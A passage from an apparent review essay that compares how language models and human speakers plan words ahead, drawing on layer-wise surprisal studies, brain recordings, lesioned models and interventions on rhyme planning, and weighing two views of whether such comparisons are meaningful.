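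Kuribayashi and colleagues looked at reading. They calculated surprisal, $-\log p$ of the word that actually came next, from each layer of 21 models, and tested how well it predicted 15 sets of human data. One collection of stories allows a direct comparison between a fast and a slow task. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. The figures below show how much surprisal improved the predictions, using the logit lens and averaging over models (higher is better):

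| Layers | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

Across all the data, early layers predicted self-paced reading times and the length of readers' first look at a word (about 200 milliseconds) relatively better. Later layers did relatively better on the Maze task and the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Kuribayashi and colleagues see a parallel between the order of the layers and that of human processing.

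Their data also give reasons for doubt. The pattern didn't clearly extend to other measures, such as the time people spend on a word when they return to it. Which layers match best can also depend on the lens. With the logit lens, the first fifth of the layers best matched one set of N400 data, but with the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, the last fifth did. Depth is a poor measure of time if changing the lens can move the best match from one end of a model to the other.

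The researchers themselves suggest that layer depth may track how much context a task needs rather than how long it takes, and that slow tasks may simply need more context. Surprisal from early layers resembles that of a simple model that sees only the previous word, while later layers use more of the context. The Maze task also seems to require more context than ordinary reading. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), Kuribayashi and colleagues later found that shallow layers fit natural reading better and deep layers fit the difficulty of hard sentence structures, which is also consistent with this explanation.

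These studies assign a layer to a whole dataset. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, calculated a depth for each word. If $s_i$ is the word's surprisal after layer $i$, and $v_i$ is the relative depth of the step from layer $i-1$ to layer $i$, then the word's resolution depth is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

Two words can have the same final surprisal but different values of $D$. Suppose the surprisal of both words falls from 10 to 2 over four layers. If the first word's surprisal falls by 6, 1, 1 and 0, its $D$ is about 0.22. If the second word's falls by 0, 1, 1 and 6, its $D$ is about 0.78, because the model settles on that word later.

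Using ten models and nearly 82,000 words from eight English reading datasets, Riccio and Maturo found that people read late-resolving words more slowly than equally surprising early-resolving ones. The effect was small, and adding $D$ improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word. When they treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average improvement was no longer reliable. However, in seven of the eight datasets, $D$ did better than a version calculated with the layers in random order, so layer order probably carries some information about reading time.

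Brain recordings give a stronger correlation. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) used recordings from patients with electrodes on the brain who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They predicted the brain activity around each word from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. In a frontal language area, deeper layers best predicted later activity, and the correlation between layer and time was 0.85 for words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. They found no such order in an area near the auditory cortex.

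A correlation like this shows that the order is similar, but it doesn't show that each layer corresponds to the same amount of time. If the first 24 layers corresponded to 50 milliseconds and the last 24 to 300, the correlation would still be about 0.94. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) examines whether such matches reflect a hierarchy that models and brains share, or local similarities that depend on the analysis. It argues that finding brain regions that best match different layers isn't enough to settle this.

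None of these studies measures planning scope. Readers and listeners respond to words that someone else chose, and most of Hu and colleagues' participants chose between answers or judged arguments. Typing "Springfield" does count as production, but it involves producing only a single answer.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) examines something closer to speaking. Researchers damaged models at different depths and compared the errors in their output with the symptoms of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Several problems with meaning came mainly from damage to the first half of the layers. The researchers speculate that later layers are free to put the content into text, which would be the model's nearest equivalent to articulation. That order resembles the human one, from message to sound. But studies that use a model's layers to predict brain activity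 usually find the best match in the middle or late layers. The researchers think the results differ because damage shows which layers a model needs, whereas prediction shows which layers contain the information. If so, even within a single model, the location of meaning depends on the method used to find it, and we can't match it to a stage of human speech until we decide which method to trust.

### Exchanging the criteria

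We can apply each field's test of planning to the other's results instead of converting units. Under Hanna and Ameisen's test, a model plans only if an early representation causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to that word. They object that most earlier work on models looked for a goal in the hidden states but not for reasoning towards that goal. The same objection applies to much of the human evidence.

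Onset times, eye movements and brain recordings don't meet the causal requirement, because nobody changes the representation itself. When Konopka added a second dress to a picture, she changed what speakers saw, which could have changed several things in their minds at once. A distractor is more specific, but it changes only the timing, so it can't show that early activity for "bag" later made the speaker say it.

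Electrical stimulation interferes with the brain directly. *Timing and location of speech errors induced by direct cortical stimulation* reports how long patients took to stop talking after researchers stimulated their brains. In principle, this delay could measure planning scope. If the current interrupted only the choice of new words, a speaker should be able to finish the words she had already prepared, and we could count them. But if it interrupted the control of her mouth, she would stop at once, no matter how far ahead she had planned. Neither kind of interruption would replace one planned word with another, whereas patching can replace "fright" with "fear".

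The best human evidence for the backward part of the test comes from words whose form depends on the next word. In French, for example, speakers pronounce a "t" at the end of "grand" before "ami" (friend) but not before "chat" (cat). If we replace a picture of a cat with one of a friend, the speaker adds the "t". However, this intervention directly changes only the picture, not the speaker's plan.

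None of these human findings fully passes the test used for models, because experimenters can't edit one word in a brain. People do plan words, since a speaker can tell you the last word of her sentence before she begins, and then say the sentence. If a model passes the test where people fail, this may show only that its hidden states are easier to change.

The psychologists' criterion is readiness before output begins. On one reading, this means that something was in fact ready by then. Several model findings meet that criterion, including the "rabbit" features at the line break and the "accountant" features that Qwen-3 14B had before it wrote "an". Most of the couplets that Hanna and Ameisen traced in the larger Qwen-3 models would not, because the rhyme influenced the line only partway through. These models are more like speakers who plan while they talk.

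If a word counts as ready only when output could not have begun without it, almost no words qualify. Claude 3.5 Haiku started its line without delay even when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit". By this criterion, every transformer has a planning scope of one token, whatever it represents about the rest of the line.

Each criterion, applied strictly to the other side, therefore gives everyone the same result, so it can't distinguish a good planner from a poor one. A more useful criterion is what must be ready for the output to be correct. To get "an accountant" or "grand ami" right, a model or a speaker has to know something about the noun before finishing the word in front of it. This puts people and models on the same scale, measured in words ahead. But it works only where grammar makes one word depend on a later one, and in these examples the distance is a word or two. It can't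 show whether a speaker or model prepared more than the grammar required.

### Two views of what we are comparing

One view is that planning is a pattern of cause and effect, and that it doesn't matter what kind of system the pattern occurs in. Hanna and Ameisen wrote their definition for language models, but it fits this view because it doesn't mention layers or attention, so we can apply it to a speaker unchanged. If different units ruled out a comparison, we couldn't compare a typist's planning with a pianist's either. In each case, we can ask whether changing the later item, and nothing else, would have changed something earlier.

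Kuribayashi and colleagues discuss the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for studying any system that processes information: what it computes, by what procedure, and in what physical form. A defender of the first view can say that brains and transformers differ in physical form but may share a goal and parts of a procedure. Both have to produce words one after another and make them fit together.

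Some similarities seem to go beyond the goal. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) found that the pattern of brain activity for each speech sound or word keeps changing as people speak, much as Zhang and colleagues found for typing. The paper compares this to the way a transformer marks the position of each token, which keeps neighbouring tokens from interfering with one another. If the comparison is right, people and models keep several units in order in similar ways, but that wouldn't show that they choose words equally far ahead.

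The other view is that a measurement of planning means something only within a theory of how that particular system works. Meyer concluded from a delay of about 25 milliseconds that speakers had selected the lemma of a second noun. This assumes that speakers select lemmas before sounds and that related lemmas compete. A transformer has no separate stages for selecting lemmas and sounds. The order may even be reversed, since Qwen-3 14B carried the sound "-ayed" into its second line before any clear sign of the word "laid". On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether Qwen-3 had selected a lemma by then, or at which layer a speaker chose "bag".

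This caution applies even to comparisons between models. The mutual information values in *Internal Planning in Language Models* can be compared only with others from the same experiment, so they are unlikely to be comparable with a human speaker's delay in milliseconds.

The review *Linguistics and human brain* describes a related dispute about whether language models handle sentence structure with the same kind of hierarchical computation as the brain or reach similar results by learning statistics from a great deal of text. The second view suggests that a model and a speaker could also show the same planning effect for unrelated reasons.

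Suppose the matched experiment found a clash effect in both people and Qwen-3. On the first view, we would have measured the same thing twice, because a noun influenced an article from two words away in both cases. On the second view, we would have two effects to explain. The speaker may start late because "a" and "an" compete, while the model may assign some probability to "an" because "an elephant" is a common phrase. To show that the effects were the same, we would have to find out what produced each one.

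Boosting and suppressing the noun would partly answer this objection. If making "elephant" more active increased the effect in both speakers and models, the resemblance would be less likely to be a coincidence. This wouldn't show that speakers and models have the same stages of planning, but the first view doesn't require that. The first view therefore seems right for claims about whether a later word influences an earlier one, and over what distance. The second seems right for claims about which stage of planning is complete, or how much planning has taken place.

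They still disagree about time pressure. People can start sooner by planning less, as they did when answering Ferreira and Swets's sums, whereas a model can't save time that way. Someone who holds the first view sees this as a difference in how planning affects speed. Someone who holds the second sees weighing preparation against delay as part of human planning, so a system that never faces that choice is doing something else.
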